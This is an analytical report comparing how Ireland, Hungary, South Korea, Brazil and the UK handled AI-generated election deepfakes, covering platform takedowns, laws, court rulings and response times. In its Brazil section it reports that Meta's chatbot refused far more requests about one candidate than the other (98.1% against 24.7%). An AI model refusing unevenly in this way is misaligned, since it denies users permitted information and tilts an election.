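An AI-generated video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting Ireland's presidential race appeared late at night, after a televised debate (Culloty, *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, 2025). Accounts differ on how long it stayed up. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that it was live for almost 12 hours, with almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares, and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company.

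Art O'Leary, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, remembers a faster response. He told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 22:30 and contacted Meta before midnight, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. He said in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians* that the account was already suspended when he got up at four in the morning. If his staff caught the video within minutes of its posting, as he also claimed, it was up for less than six hours.

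Both accounts could be right if the video went up on Tuesday afternoon, but that would mean nobody at the Electoral Commission noticed it for six hours. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* dates Meta's removal to Tuesday, which fits O'Leary's account better. His times are the most precise, though he was defending his own office's work.

The size of the audience is also uncertain. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports more than 160,000 views on Facebook, over five times the Irish Times figure. The higher count may include other videos from the same account.

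The video remained available elsewhere after Meta removed it from Facebook. YouTube had labelled its copy as synthetic, and the channel was still active on Wednesday morning, but YouTube later terminated it for impersonation. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that people could still watch the video on X, where it had also drawn tens of thousands of views.

The response looks much slower when measured from the account's first fakes. Some of its videos had been on YouTube for over a month. In one, an AI copy of an RTÉ presenter announced that 56% of the ballots coming in were spoilt. Taking down the channel in September would have removed the account's YouTube outlet before the Connolly video was made.

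Meta said the account had broken its rule against impersonating people and organisations. It did not cite its policy on AI-made media, which mostly leads to labels. The account's name and branding probably made the decision easier, because a moderator did not have to work out whether Connolly had really said the words attributed to her.

### Why no Irish authority could order a removal

Connolly called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters". Her campaign reported it to the platforms and filed a formal complaint with the Electoral Commission, which could do little except pass on a request. "We have no regulatory authority here," O'Leary told the committee.

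Part 5 of Ireland's Electoral Reform Act 2022 would let the Electoral Commission investigate online disinformation and compel platforms to remove it during elections, but the government had not brought these powers into force by the time of the vote. The Irish Times' *New election laws delayed after EU and social media giants object* (2023) attributes the delay to the European Commission's concerns, which were probably about overlap with the DSA. EU officials had in effect helped delay a national removal power without creating an equivalent EU one.

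Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, contacted Meta to ask what it had done and remind it of its duties under the DSA. The regulator's chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, said in RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* that its role was to assess whether the platforms had acted appropriately and send its evaluation to the European Commission, not to ask for the video to come down. A spokesman in Brussels said the Commission knew of the video and was in touch with the Irish authorities, according to The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025). Three public bodies responded within about two days, but none of them could order any action before Friday.

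Connolly could have gone to court, but Jane Bourke, an intellectual property lawyer, called meaningful legal action "a challenge" because a claimant has to rely on a patchwork of rights such as defamation (Law Society of Ireland, *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'*, 2025).

Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes. Demény and colleagues write that the video caused considerable confusion and that her support fell from 44% three days before the vote to 40% the day before. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the figures come from separate polls and the second was headlined as showing that Connolly had extended her lead.

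### What happened to the other Irish fakes

O'Brien and Culloty's team used the Rapid Response System to report 177 posts and accounts, including 26 AI-made items that seemed to break the platforms' own rules:

| Platform | AI-made items reported | Items acted on |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 10 | 5 |
| YouTube | 9 | 8 |
| Instagram | 3 | 0 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 0 |

The Facebook figure evidently leaves out the Connolly bulletin, probably because the Electoral Commission had reported it separately. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Meta's quick response to one alarming video was not typical. The platforms' decisions were a bigger problem than their speed. Across all kinds of reports, TikTok responded in six hours on average and Meta in eight, but Meta usually declined to act. YouTube mostly added a label, which disappears if somebody downloads the video and posts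 it elsewhere.

Platforms acted on all 49 reports of ballot photographs. Irish law specifically bans sharing such pictures before the polls close. Platforms acted on half of the AI-made items, which fell under the DSA's general duty and the platforms' own rules. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a ballot photograph is much easier to judge than a deepfake.

ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) looked for labels independently of the reporting system. Of 43 election posts containing AI-made media, 14% were labelled. Most of the material was crude, and some was obviously a joke, such as Connolly and Humphreys riding donkeys. An unlabelled TikTok video in which a fake Connolly said she loved "money, the banks and Hamas" was still up a week after the vote. It had drawn about 4,500 views, far fewer than the Hungarian videos.

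### The Hungarian campaign videos

Hungary voted on 12 April 2026, with Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party facing Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Demény and colleagues concluded that no other EU country had seen deepfakes from government actors on such a scale. They found that Fidesz and organisations linked to it were the main users. The National Resistance Movement, known by its Hungarian initials NEM, published the most.

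| Date | Publisher | What the video showed | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | NEM | A cartoon about Tisza's supposed plans | 28 million |
| 17 October | NEM | Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | 7.4 million |
| 28 October | Balázs Orbán, campaign chief | Magyar announcing pension cuts | 500,000 |
| 31 October | NEM | Magyar helping to seize a young man for the army | 10 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Viktor Orbán | Ursula von der Leyen giving Magyar orders by phone | 1.8 million |
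| 4–7 February | Ellenszél, linked to an opposition party | Six fake interviews with Hungarians abroad who back Orbán | 141,000–330,000 each |
| 18 February | Fidesz's Budapest branch | A girl waiting for her father, who is executed in a war | 700,000 |

The seven NEM videos for which the study gives figures drew about 85 million views in total, more than ten for each of Hungary's 8.1 million eligible voters. A view is counted each time a video starts to play, so the total includes repeat views and people who scrolled on after a second. Even so, it is far larger than the Slovak clip's 100,000 or so.

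Only some of these videos are deepfakes in the strict sense. Nobody would mistake the cartoon for a recording, and Orbán wrote in his post that he had used AI for the von der Leyen scene. The pension video is the clearest case of deception, since it made Magyar appear to say things that other people had said. The prime minister's political director posted it under his own name.

Platforms treated the two kinds of publisher differently. Meta and YouTube removed the anonymous account that posed as a broadcaster, which broke their rules on impersonation. A party posting from its own page does not impersonate another publisher, and Demény and colleagues found that AI videos with false or dehumanising content could appear on platforms without obstruction. There is a reasonable case for leaving openly partisan videos up, because voters know who published them and can punish the publisher, and the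 target knows whom to sue.

Magyar announced a criminal complaint against Balázs Orbán over the pension video, and in February he announced legal proceedings over the von der Leyen video and urged supporters to report it to Meta, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*. Hungary has no general rule on AI in political communication, but making a false recording that could damage someone's honour is a crime. No outcome of either case is publicly known. Demény and colleagues note that such remedies come after the event and do little against content that spreads quickly during a campaign.

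Fidesz supporters also accused Meta of restricting their posts to help the opposition. Nilsson-Julien (2026) examined these claims for Euronews and found them baseless. Removing the prime minister's videos would have drawn many more such accusations.

### The advertisements that were not supposed to run

Most of the largest audiences came from paid advertising. Google had stopped accepting political ads in the EU in September 2025, and Meta had done so in October, because neither wanted to comply with a new EU regulation that requires labels on political ads, limits on targeting, and archives that the public can search. The withdrawal should have made paid deepfakes impossible on Facebook. It also removed evidence. O'Brien and Culloty found that Google deleted its archive of political ads and Meta removed the records of at least 83 ads from the Irish campaign.

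NEM's advertisements got past Meta's filter anyway. From 23 December to 1 January, it ran seven ads for a video in which Tisza's Father Christmas brings unpleasant presents for every generation of a family. The ads reached at least 1.9 million people, and Meta classified them as political only after they had finished running.

Pages with no known owner did the same on a smaller scale. Two of them, "Not our war" and "Not our way", together placed 473 ads aimed at a single constituency near Budapest where the justice minister was standing for re-election. The constituency had 76,000 voters, and four of the pages' videos drew 182,000 to 210,000 views each. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) describes a similar page, "Kutyakalandok" ("Dog Adventures"), which ran 121 ads for five AI-made videos between 20 February and 10 April, two days before the vote. Meta classified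 all 121 as political.

WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) cites the "Not our war" videos, which showed fathers and husbands sent to die at the front, as examples of AI content that can influence people without being a fully deceptive deepfake. An automated filter may have missed them because a video of an invented soldier names no candidate. A rule about faked politicians would not have covered these ads, but Meta could have caught them by enforcing its own ban.

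Political Capital (2026) concluded after the election that most political ads had disappeared under the ban, but that serious weaknesses in the platforms' filters still let some reach substantial audiences. These lapses look more like a DSA matter than the Connolly video does, because a platform's own system failed repeatedly over six months.

Demény and colleagues describe a late-March telephone poll of 1,000 adults in which 73% said they had seen a political video on social media that they thought was made or altered with AI. The share was 88% among Tisza voters and 53% among Fidesz voters, who may have seen fewer such videos or been less likely to recognise them. Of all respondents, 37% had believed a video that later turned out to be AI-made, and 90% found such videos unacceptable in politics. Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats, so the videos did not prevent a Fidesz defeat, but their effect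 on the result is unknown.

### The Oversight Board's abandoned case

The Oversight Board had a chance to rule on a Hungarian video. On 4 November 2025 the administrator of a political Facebook page posted an eight-second clip, apparently AI-made, in which Magyar raged about campaign robocalls. The post drew over 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it in the next 20 days. One of those reports went to review on 24 November, and an automated decision left the post up (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026). No fact-checker had rated it.

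The user who had made that report appealed, and the Board took the case on 23 April 2026, eleven days after the election. On 12 May it had to drop the case without a decision because the person who had posted the video had deleted it.

Meta had defended its choice in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). It saw no interference with political processes, and it thought the video needed no label because it seemed meant as comedy and was therefore unlikely to pose a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public. It also told the Board that the post had appeared "well in advance" of the April vote.

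Meta was probably right about this clip, since nearly half of the 3,000 reactions to it were laughing ones. The argument about timing is much weaker, because it would also apply to the pension video, posted a week earlier, and a fake about pensions can influence a campaign for months. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, told the Board that a label should apply whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. But Demény and colleagues cite research in which deepfake videos kept influencing people who had seen a warning.

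Nine days after dropping the Hungarian case, the Board took up a similar one about an apparently AI-made video of a British Labour politician. Meta describes the case in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). It is unclear whether the Board has ruled.

### Compared with Slovakia in 2023

| | Slovakia, 2023 | Ireland, 2025 | Hungary, Magyar robocall clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the vote | 2 days | 3 days | 159 days |
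| Who posted it | Hidden account, then politicians | Fake news account | Administrator of a political page |
| Meta's response | Labels and some removals, about 7 hours after the Facebook post | Account removed in under 6 hours or almost 12 | No label or removal after 20 days |
| Where it remained | Telegram, and Facebook with a label | X | Facebook, until the user deleted it |

Meta took stronger action in Ireland than in Slovakia two years earlier, removing the whole account, but it was not clearly faster. Officials were better prepared, since the Irish Electoral Commission had a priority channel to Meta. The DSA may have encouraged Meta to keep such a channel open, but O'Leary relied on a working relationship and had no legal power to use if that failed.

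The Irish fake was also easier to disprove than the Slovak audio, because anyone could check whether Connolly was still a candidate. She could publicly deny it the next day, since no silence period like Slovakia's applied.

In December 2024, the European Commission used the DSA to open formal proceedings against TikTok after Romania's presidential vote. Those proceedings concerned TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political advertising, not deepfakes. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened proceedings or imposed a fine over the Connolly video or the Hungarian advertisements, or what it did with the evaluation that Godfrey promised to send. The DSA was binding and in force at both elections, but asking Meta what it had done did not amount to applying the law. Without a formal order or penalty, the DSA does not yet count as a lasting rule on election deepfakes.

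## South Korea and Brazil: rules written before a major incident

South Korea and Brazil had specific bans on election deepfakes by early 2024, before either country had a scandal like Slovakia's. South Korea has since held three major elections under its ban, and Brazil has held two. Irish and Hungarian officials, by contrast, had only a general European law to work with when fakes appeared.

### The South Korean ban

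South Korea's National Assembly added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act in December 2023. In the 90 days before a vote, it is a crime to produce or distribute AI-made campaign audio, images or video that are hard to tell from the real thing. Labelling the material is not a defence in that period, though campaigns may use labelled material earlier. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, according to 楊 (2026), in *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳* ("Police raid South Gyeongsang provincial office in deepfake case").

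It is unclear whether legislators had a particular clip in mind. The Slovak recording was less than three months old when they voted, but South Korea also had its own examples. In the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's team openly used an AI avatar of him to answer voters' questions, and a clip later that year seemed to show the avatar backing a local candidate. Politicians could see the risk from such cases without a large-scale deception.

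The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, 72 days before the parliamentary election of 10 April. The Korea Herald (2024) reported that by 16 February the National Election Commission had found 129 deepfakes it considered illegal.

The best-known fake of that campaign fitted the new ban poorly. In a 46-second clip, President Yoon seemed to confess that he had ruined the country. Police asked the state body that reviews online content to block the clip, and it did so within days, at an emergency meeting on 23 February. But the clip had apparently been on TikTok since November, about three months before the block, under a title that described it as imaginary. It was also a cheapfake, which police concluded somebody had made by cutting up one of Yoon's 2022 campaign speeches. The officials who blocked it used their ordinary powers over online content.

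### What the South Korean counts measure

The commission's main tool is a request to a platform to delete a post. The numbers grew enormously after 2024:

| Election | Deletion requests for deepfake posts |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary, April 2024 | 388 |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 |
| Local, June 2026 | More than 10,300 with six days left |

The first two figures come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The third comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, which predicted that the 2026 total would pass the 2025 one. Worse behaviour by campaigns can't explain all of the 27-fold jump in a single year. Good AI video tools became cheap in those months, a presidential race attracts more attention than a parliamentary one, and the commission was probably searching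 harder. Nobody has published figures that would separate these causes.

Few of the posts led to anything more than a request. When the 2026 count of requests stood at 8,832, the authorities had issued two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*, or about one formal step for every 250 requests. The article also reports that the commission first complained to the police under the deepfake provisions on 9 February 2026, two years after they took effect. It accused a candidate named Park of spreading false information with deepfake technology, and he withdrew two weeks later. The complaint came 114 days before the vote, so the 90-day ban did not yet apply, and the case must have rested on the related rules about false information.

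Police were busier, but their figures are too broad to show how often they used the ban. According to Digital Today, they had caught 921 people for false propaganda of all kinds by 27 May, up from 371 in mid-April. After the vote, they counted 4,191 suspects for all election offences and had detained eight of them. 안 (2026) reports in *경찰, 지방선거 선거사범 4191명 단속…3건 중 1건은 가짜뉴스 유포* ("Police catch 4,191 election offenders") that false information accounted for one case in three and that some of it was AI-made.

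In the most serious known case, police searched the offices of South Gyeongsang province on 9 June 2026, six days after the election. They suspected that the governor, Park Wan-su, had used public employees to make and spread fake videos of his challenger, Kim Kyoung-soo. Exit polls had put Kim ahead by 54.3% to 45.7%. The search was quick for a criminal investigation, but no conviction is publicly known. If the allegation is true, the threat of seven years in prison did not deter the governor's office.

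It is harder to establish how quickly the platforms obeyed the deletion requests. The commission gave Jung Heeyong, an opposition member of parliament, data on 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds that it had detected over four elections from 2022 to 2025. Only 11,105 of them, about 4%, were still online despite its requests, a few after almost four years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. But the worst delays were on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, where a fake can reach a large audience.

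### Brazil's electoral court and its deadline

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes between candidates. A 1997 law requires the court to issue all the instructions for an election by 5 March of that year. It adopted its first rules on AI on 27 February 2024 and revised them on 2 March 2026, both within a week of the deadline. This schedule explains the timing better than any deepfake clip does. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the 2026 changes, mentioned no incident in the vote that accompanies TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), only the wish to prevent "unwanted surprises" at the most critical time.

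Brazil's 2024 rules have three main parts. Campaigns must label AI-made material and name the technology they used. The rules ban synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies "even with authorization", as quoted in a TSE (2026) judgment, and as originally written it covered material whether or not it was realistic. Platforms share liability if they fail to take down prohibited material immediately during the election period.

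The Brazilian ban therefore covers several fakes that other countries' rules missed. Golkar's video of Suharto would have broken it, even though Golkar was open about using AI, because the video used a dead man's face to win votes. The videos of Indonesian candidates speaking fluent Arabic would have broken it too, because the ban also applies to fakes that flatter their subjects. According to guidance from MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service, a candidate who uses such material may lose the right to stand, or lose the office if elected.

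### The 2024 municipal elections

The TSE took much longer to settle a case than to write a rule. In the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, Evandro Leitão's campaign used a video in which the images and voices of international public figures had been altered to make them seem to support him. A regional court allowed the video, but a TSE justice reversed that decision, and on 8 May 2026 the full TSE unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal. It held that the campaign was liable for a fine even without proof of intent. The judgment came 19 months after the first round of voting, and Leitão had been mayor for most of that time.

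Even so, this is the clearest example so far of an authority applying a deepfake rule to a named politician and winning. The rule was still in force at the next national election, so it meets the test for lasting. South Korea's ban meets it more narrowly, mainly through deletion requests and warnings.

### What Brazil changed for 2026

The most important addition bans new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that period, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content, even with a label. Platforms must remove it at once on their own initiative, without a court order. The Slovak clip would have fallen inside this period. Unlike Slovakia's silence period, Brazil's ban covers only synthetic material, so rivals and newspapers can still respond.

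Several other changes address weaknesses that slowed the response elsewhere:

- **Copies.** Once a platform knows that the court has ordered a post down, it must also remove identical or nearly identical copies without a new order. In India, officials had to assess re-uploads again.
- **Proof.** When it would be too hard for the complainant to show that a clip is fake, a judge may require the person responsible to prove that it is lawful and explain how they used AI.
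- **Expertise.** Electoral courts may sign agreements with universities and other bodies to have specialists examine suspect recordings.
- **Planning.** Platforms must file compliance plans with measurable targets, and they cannot register to sell political promotion without one.

The court also set rules for AI companies. Chatbots may not recommend or rank candidates, even when a user asks, and AI services may not make sexual images of candidates. The ban on sexual images responds to a pattern of people using deepfakes to discredit women running for office, which Azevedo describes in a dissertation on Brazilian election cases.

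The court's rules, including the 72-hour ban, exempt messages that people send by choice in private or in restricted groups, where much of Brazil's political material circulates. A recording of a cloned voice sent to a family WhatsApp group on the Saturday before a vote would be outside the rules on election advertising until someone posted it publicly.

### The imprisoned ex-president's endorsement

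On 25 July, the Liberal Party's convention openly showed the most prominent fake of the 2026 campaign, a video of an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for president. The real Bolsonaro was in prison, serving 27 years for leading a coup attempt. Parties allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the TSE for an urgent order against the video, and two senior judges, Nunes Marques of the TSE and Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court, publicly disagreed about it, as Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reports.

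| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the convention video |
|---|---|---|
| TSE approves the revised rules | 2 March | 145 before |
| Convention shows the AI Bolsonaro | 25 July | 0 |
| TSE declines to punish it | 1 September | 38 |
| First round | 4 October | 71 |
| TSE president suspends posts attacking Lula's campaign | 21 October | 88 |
| Run-off | 25 October | 92 |
| TSE fines Meta | 10 November | 108 |

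The court refused the order by 4 votes to 3. The majority treated the video as part of a private event before the candidacy was official, according to AP (2026). The justices also narrowed the ban by requiring a deepfake to be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and by holding, by 5 votes to 2, that the ban covers only election advertising. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement there into early campaigning.

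The realism test makes sense because it exempts cartoons and focuses on material that can deceive. The ruling on conventions is harder to defend. A party can now show a fake endorsement to its own members, stream it, and let supporters spread it, and the court may have to examine the context of each copy. The timing was also poor, because campaigns learned the legal meaning of "deepfake" only 33 days before the first round. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026), more than 50 pending cases could depend on the decision, some about invented endorsements and others about opinion polls that never took place.

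### Enforcement in October 2026

The court used its rules to take down content targeting both leading candidates. In late August, Justice André Mendonça ordered the removal of a video that linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, and proposed criteria for separating deepfakes from other synthetic content (Abrão, *Mendonça manda remover deepfake que associa Flávio a Vorcaro*, 2026). Four days before the run-off, Nunes Marques, by then the TSE's president, suspended posts with artificial content attacking Lula's campaign after the campaign's lawyers listed 32 profiles (Agência Brasil, *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula*, 2026).

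No general figure for removal times in the 2026 election appears to be public. The best evidence of how platforms behaved comes from a case in which Lula's coalition mainly accused Meta of limiting the reach of his posts and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. The court gave Meta until the end of the run-off to comply with 17 orders, backed by daily fines. These included checking the labels on 1,204 posts, fixing the system that labels synthetic content, and taking down new AI material during the 72-hour ban.

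TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* reports that Meta checked the 1,204 posts but did not show that it had fixed the labelling system, and that it never delivered a progress report due within 48 hours. Some of the material it sent was in a foreign language or too general to use. According to Meta's own data, its chatbot refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before the company corrected the chatbot. The court did not find that Meta had meant to help either side.

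On 10 November the justices unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for complying late and only partially with the court's orders, not for any particular deepfake. The total covered three days at 500,000 reais and six at a million (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*; the judgment). Still, the court could fine Meta for each day it failed to respond properly, a power that Irish regulators lacked.

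### Why these two countries could move early

Both bodies built on existing systems. The South Korean commission was already policing online campaign speech on a large scale before the deepfake ban, which came after two of the four elections in Jung's data. Adding a new kind of illegal post was therefore fairly simple. Brazil's AI rules amended a 2019 resolution on election advertising that already covered false information.

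MPF's guide cites a state deputy in Paraná who lost his seat for baseless attacks on the electronic voting system. The Supreme Court restored that penalty in June 2022, so Brazilian politicians had already seen a colleague lose office over online falsehoods when AI fakes arrived. At an event covered in a TSE (2026) newsletter, Justice Dias Toffoli said the law that lets the court adjust rules on technology had allowed it to respond faster than the ordinary legislative process could have.

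That explanation is convincing for Brazil but less so for South Korea, where the legislature wrote the ban. Both countries have long restricted campaign speech, an approach American states cannot copy because of the First Amendment. *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, a study by Calabrese and Müller for the democracy organisation International IDEA, calls Brazil's regulations pioneering and recommends that the EU learn from other regions.

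### Satire, discretion and the missing evidence

The same habit makes both systems risky for satire. The Yoon clip was originally presented as an imaginary confession, but officials blocked it along with copies that had lost the original title. Brazilian judges rely heavily on labels. In an August 2026 ruling on an unlabelled AI video of Flávio Bolsonaro that had 30,600 views, the TSE reasoned that realistic images without a label fall under transparency rules rather than protected political criticism. A satirist can comply by adding a label, but the label weakens the joke, as the judge in California described.

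Courts have had to draw this line case by case. *Inteligência Artificial e Democracia* (2024) analyses one such dispute, over satirical material about politicians in Icatu, a small town in Maranhão. The realism test of September 2026 should protect cruder parody. It does not resolve the complaint of the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes, who argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar things differently. Generative AI can now create from scratch the kind of scene that once required altering a real video, so the old distinction between a deepfake and other synthetic content no longer works.

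Brazil's arrangement also concentrates power in seven justices, who write the rules, interpret them during a campaign and punish violators. A single justice can order a post down. The 4–3 split over the Bolsonaro video suggests that the outcome can depend on which justices are sitting. The reversed burden of proof would trouble lawyers in many countries, even though a judge has to give reasons for using it.

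Rechmann and Ramalho (2026), in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos*, warned in August that a TSE order on platforms could lead them to delete lawful posts in advance to look efficient. Another critic, quoted in The Rio Times, asked how Instagram was supposed to detect fakes that users, courts and even the federal police struggle to identify, when the rules don't require AI developers to watermark what their tools produce. A company that cannot tell which videos are fake also has a reason to take down the doubtful ones.

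It is much harder to say whether either ban reduced harm. A specialist told Correio Braziliense (2026) that false content in Brazil often spreads faster than institutions can respond, despite the new rules. In South Korea the number of deepfakes that officials found rose steeply after the ban, and the security company Surfshark ranks the country third worldwide for election deepfake cases since 2020 (김, 2026, *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위*, "Election deepfakes up 27% worldwide"). Surfshark counts reported cases, so a country that searches hard for fakes will rank high, and South Korea's election commission searches very hard. The total might have been even higher without the ban. Testing that would require a count of fakes in a similar country with an equally diligent commission but no ban, and no such count exists.

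## Whether a viral incident predicts a lasting rule

South Korea and Brazil had rules on election deepfakes before they had a national scandal, and both have used those rules at later elections. Most places that had a scandal have no comparable rules. In the United Kingdom, for example, fake recordings of two of the country's best-known politicians went viral within five weeks of each other in autumn 2023, and three years later ministers were still arguing against a ban.

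### The fake recordings of Starmer and Khan

On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party's annual conference opened in Liverpool, an anonymous X account posted audio in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at his staff. The account had about 3,600 followers, but the clip passed 1.5 million views within three days, according to Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer ... is genuine* (2023). Labour and two Conservative MPs, including the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, called the clip a fake.

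Nobody could prove that the Starmer recording was fake. An audio specialist told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that he had found no AI glitches and that some of his tests suggested the recording was real, though he could also clone Starmer's voice very convincingly. The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* reported that analysts in the British government and the private sector had judged the clip to be AI-generated. Tugendhat did not reply when Full Fact asked what his assessment was based on.

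X ignored Labour's requests to take the clip down, according to Bloomberg's *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry* (2024). Another fake from the same month, in which Starmer's voice says he hates Liverpool, came back on the eve of Labour's 2025 conference. Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025) reported that one X post of it had more than 270,000 views and one TikTok post more than 240,000.

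A fake audio clip of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared on 9 November 2023. In it, a cloned voice disparaged Remembrance weekend and said that a pro-Palestinian march planned for Saturday 11 November mattered more. Far-right groups spread the clip, and counter-protesters clashed with police that Saturday. Khan said the clip almost caused "serious disorder", according to the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*. It is hard to judge how much the clip contributed to the clashes, because ministers had already been attacking the march. Two days after the first post, the Metropolitan Police announced that they had reviewed the clip and that it "does not constitute a criminal offence". The BBC later traced the audio to an account called HJB News, whose owner denied making it.

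Neither clip led to a rule. The July 2024 general election took place under the Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it a crime to publish certain false statements about a candidate's character or conduct. According to a Full Fact briefing, that offence dates from an era of printed leaflets and does not explicitly address cloned voices. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, and police again found no crime.

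On 30 November 2026, almost 38 months after the Starmer clip, several members of the House of Lords called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the government refused because it saw no "reliable" way of telling what is real. That is true of the Starmer audio, but it is a poor reason to leave the Freeman video out of a ban, since anybody could ask Freeman which party he belonged to. A ban could apply only where prosecutors can prove that a recording is fake, as with any other crime.

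The debate was about the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16 and change the rules on donations. Full Fact criticises the bill for doing little about false content in *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy from misinformation*. The Lords were still considering amendments in committee that autumn (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), so a rule could still come. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that the existing law left a "weird grey area", in which the Electoral Commission has no real remit online and the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on platforms, does not cover elections.

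The Electoral Commission has also prepared by screening posts with AI. During the May 2026 local elections, its system checked about three million posts and flagged 147. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that staff judged ten to be seriously misleading and referred them to platforms or the police. The Commission aims to alert candidates within three hours of a fake's first appearance. This is much stricter on timing than India's three-hour limit, which starts only when a platform receives an order, but it leads to a notification rather than a removal. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, explained the need for the system by citing the fake Connolly bulletin in Ireland, not the British clips.

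### How long each response took

In the table below, times run from the first known public posting. "None known" means that no such response is on the public record.

| Clip | Denial or fact-check | Official reaction | Platform action | Sanction | New binding rule | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, vote-buying audio, September 2023 | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | About 10 hours | None known | None | No rule |
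| UK, Starmer audio, October 2023 | Within 3 days | Within 3 days | X refused | None known | None | No rule |
| India, Mandanna video, October 2023 | 23 days | 25 days | Unknown | 99 days | 28 months | Too early |
| UK, Khan audio, November 2023 | Within 2 days | 2 days | Unknown | Police found no crime | None | No rule |
| South Korea, Yoon clip, November 2023 | Unknown | About 3 months | About 3 months | Unknown | About 1 month, probably by coincidence | Yes, narrowly |
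| Indonesia, Suharto video, January 2024 | Openly AI-made | None known | None known | None known | 361 days | Too early |
| New Hampshire, Biden robocalls, January 2024 | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days | 213 days | 18 days | In force, no clear use |
| India, Ranveer Singh video, April 2024 | Unknown | None known | Label within 3 days | None known | 22 months | Too early |
| California, Harris video, July 2024 | Titled as parody | 2 days | None known | None known | 53 days | Mostly blocked |
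| Ireland, Connolly bulletin, October 2025 | Within 1 day | Hours | Under 6 hours, or almost 12 | None known | None known | Too early |
| Hungary, Magyar robocall video, November 2025 | Unknown | None known | None in 20 days | None known | None known | Too early |
| Brazil, AI Bolsonaro video, July 2026 | Openly AI-made | Unknown | Unknown | Court declined after 38 days | Already in place | Yes |

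Denials and official reactions usually took between a few hours and three days. The response to the Mandanna video looks slower only when counted from the day it was posted, because hardly anyone noticed it for the first three weeks. The ministry acted within days of the video going viral.

Platforms are known to have acted on five of the twelve clips, taking between a few hours and five days except in South Korea. On four others, they refused to act or no action is on record. Platforms' average response time is therefore a poor guide to what a candidate can expect, since they are more likely not to respond than to respond slowly.

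Only two of the twelve clips led to a publicly known sanction: an arrest in India after 99 days, and a telephone company's $1 million settlement in the United States after 213. Brazil's fine over a video in the Fortaleza mayoral race became final only 19 months after the vote. Indian police made an arrest within about two days over the doctored speech by Amit Shah, but that clip was a cheapfake and its target was the home minister.

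Legal changes sometimes came faster than penalties. The FCC ruled on AI voices 18 days after the Biden robocalls, long before it fined anybody. A regulator can reinterpret an old statute without the suspect, evidence and hearing needed to punish someone.

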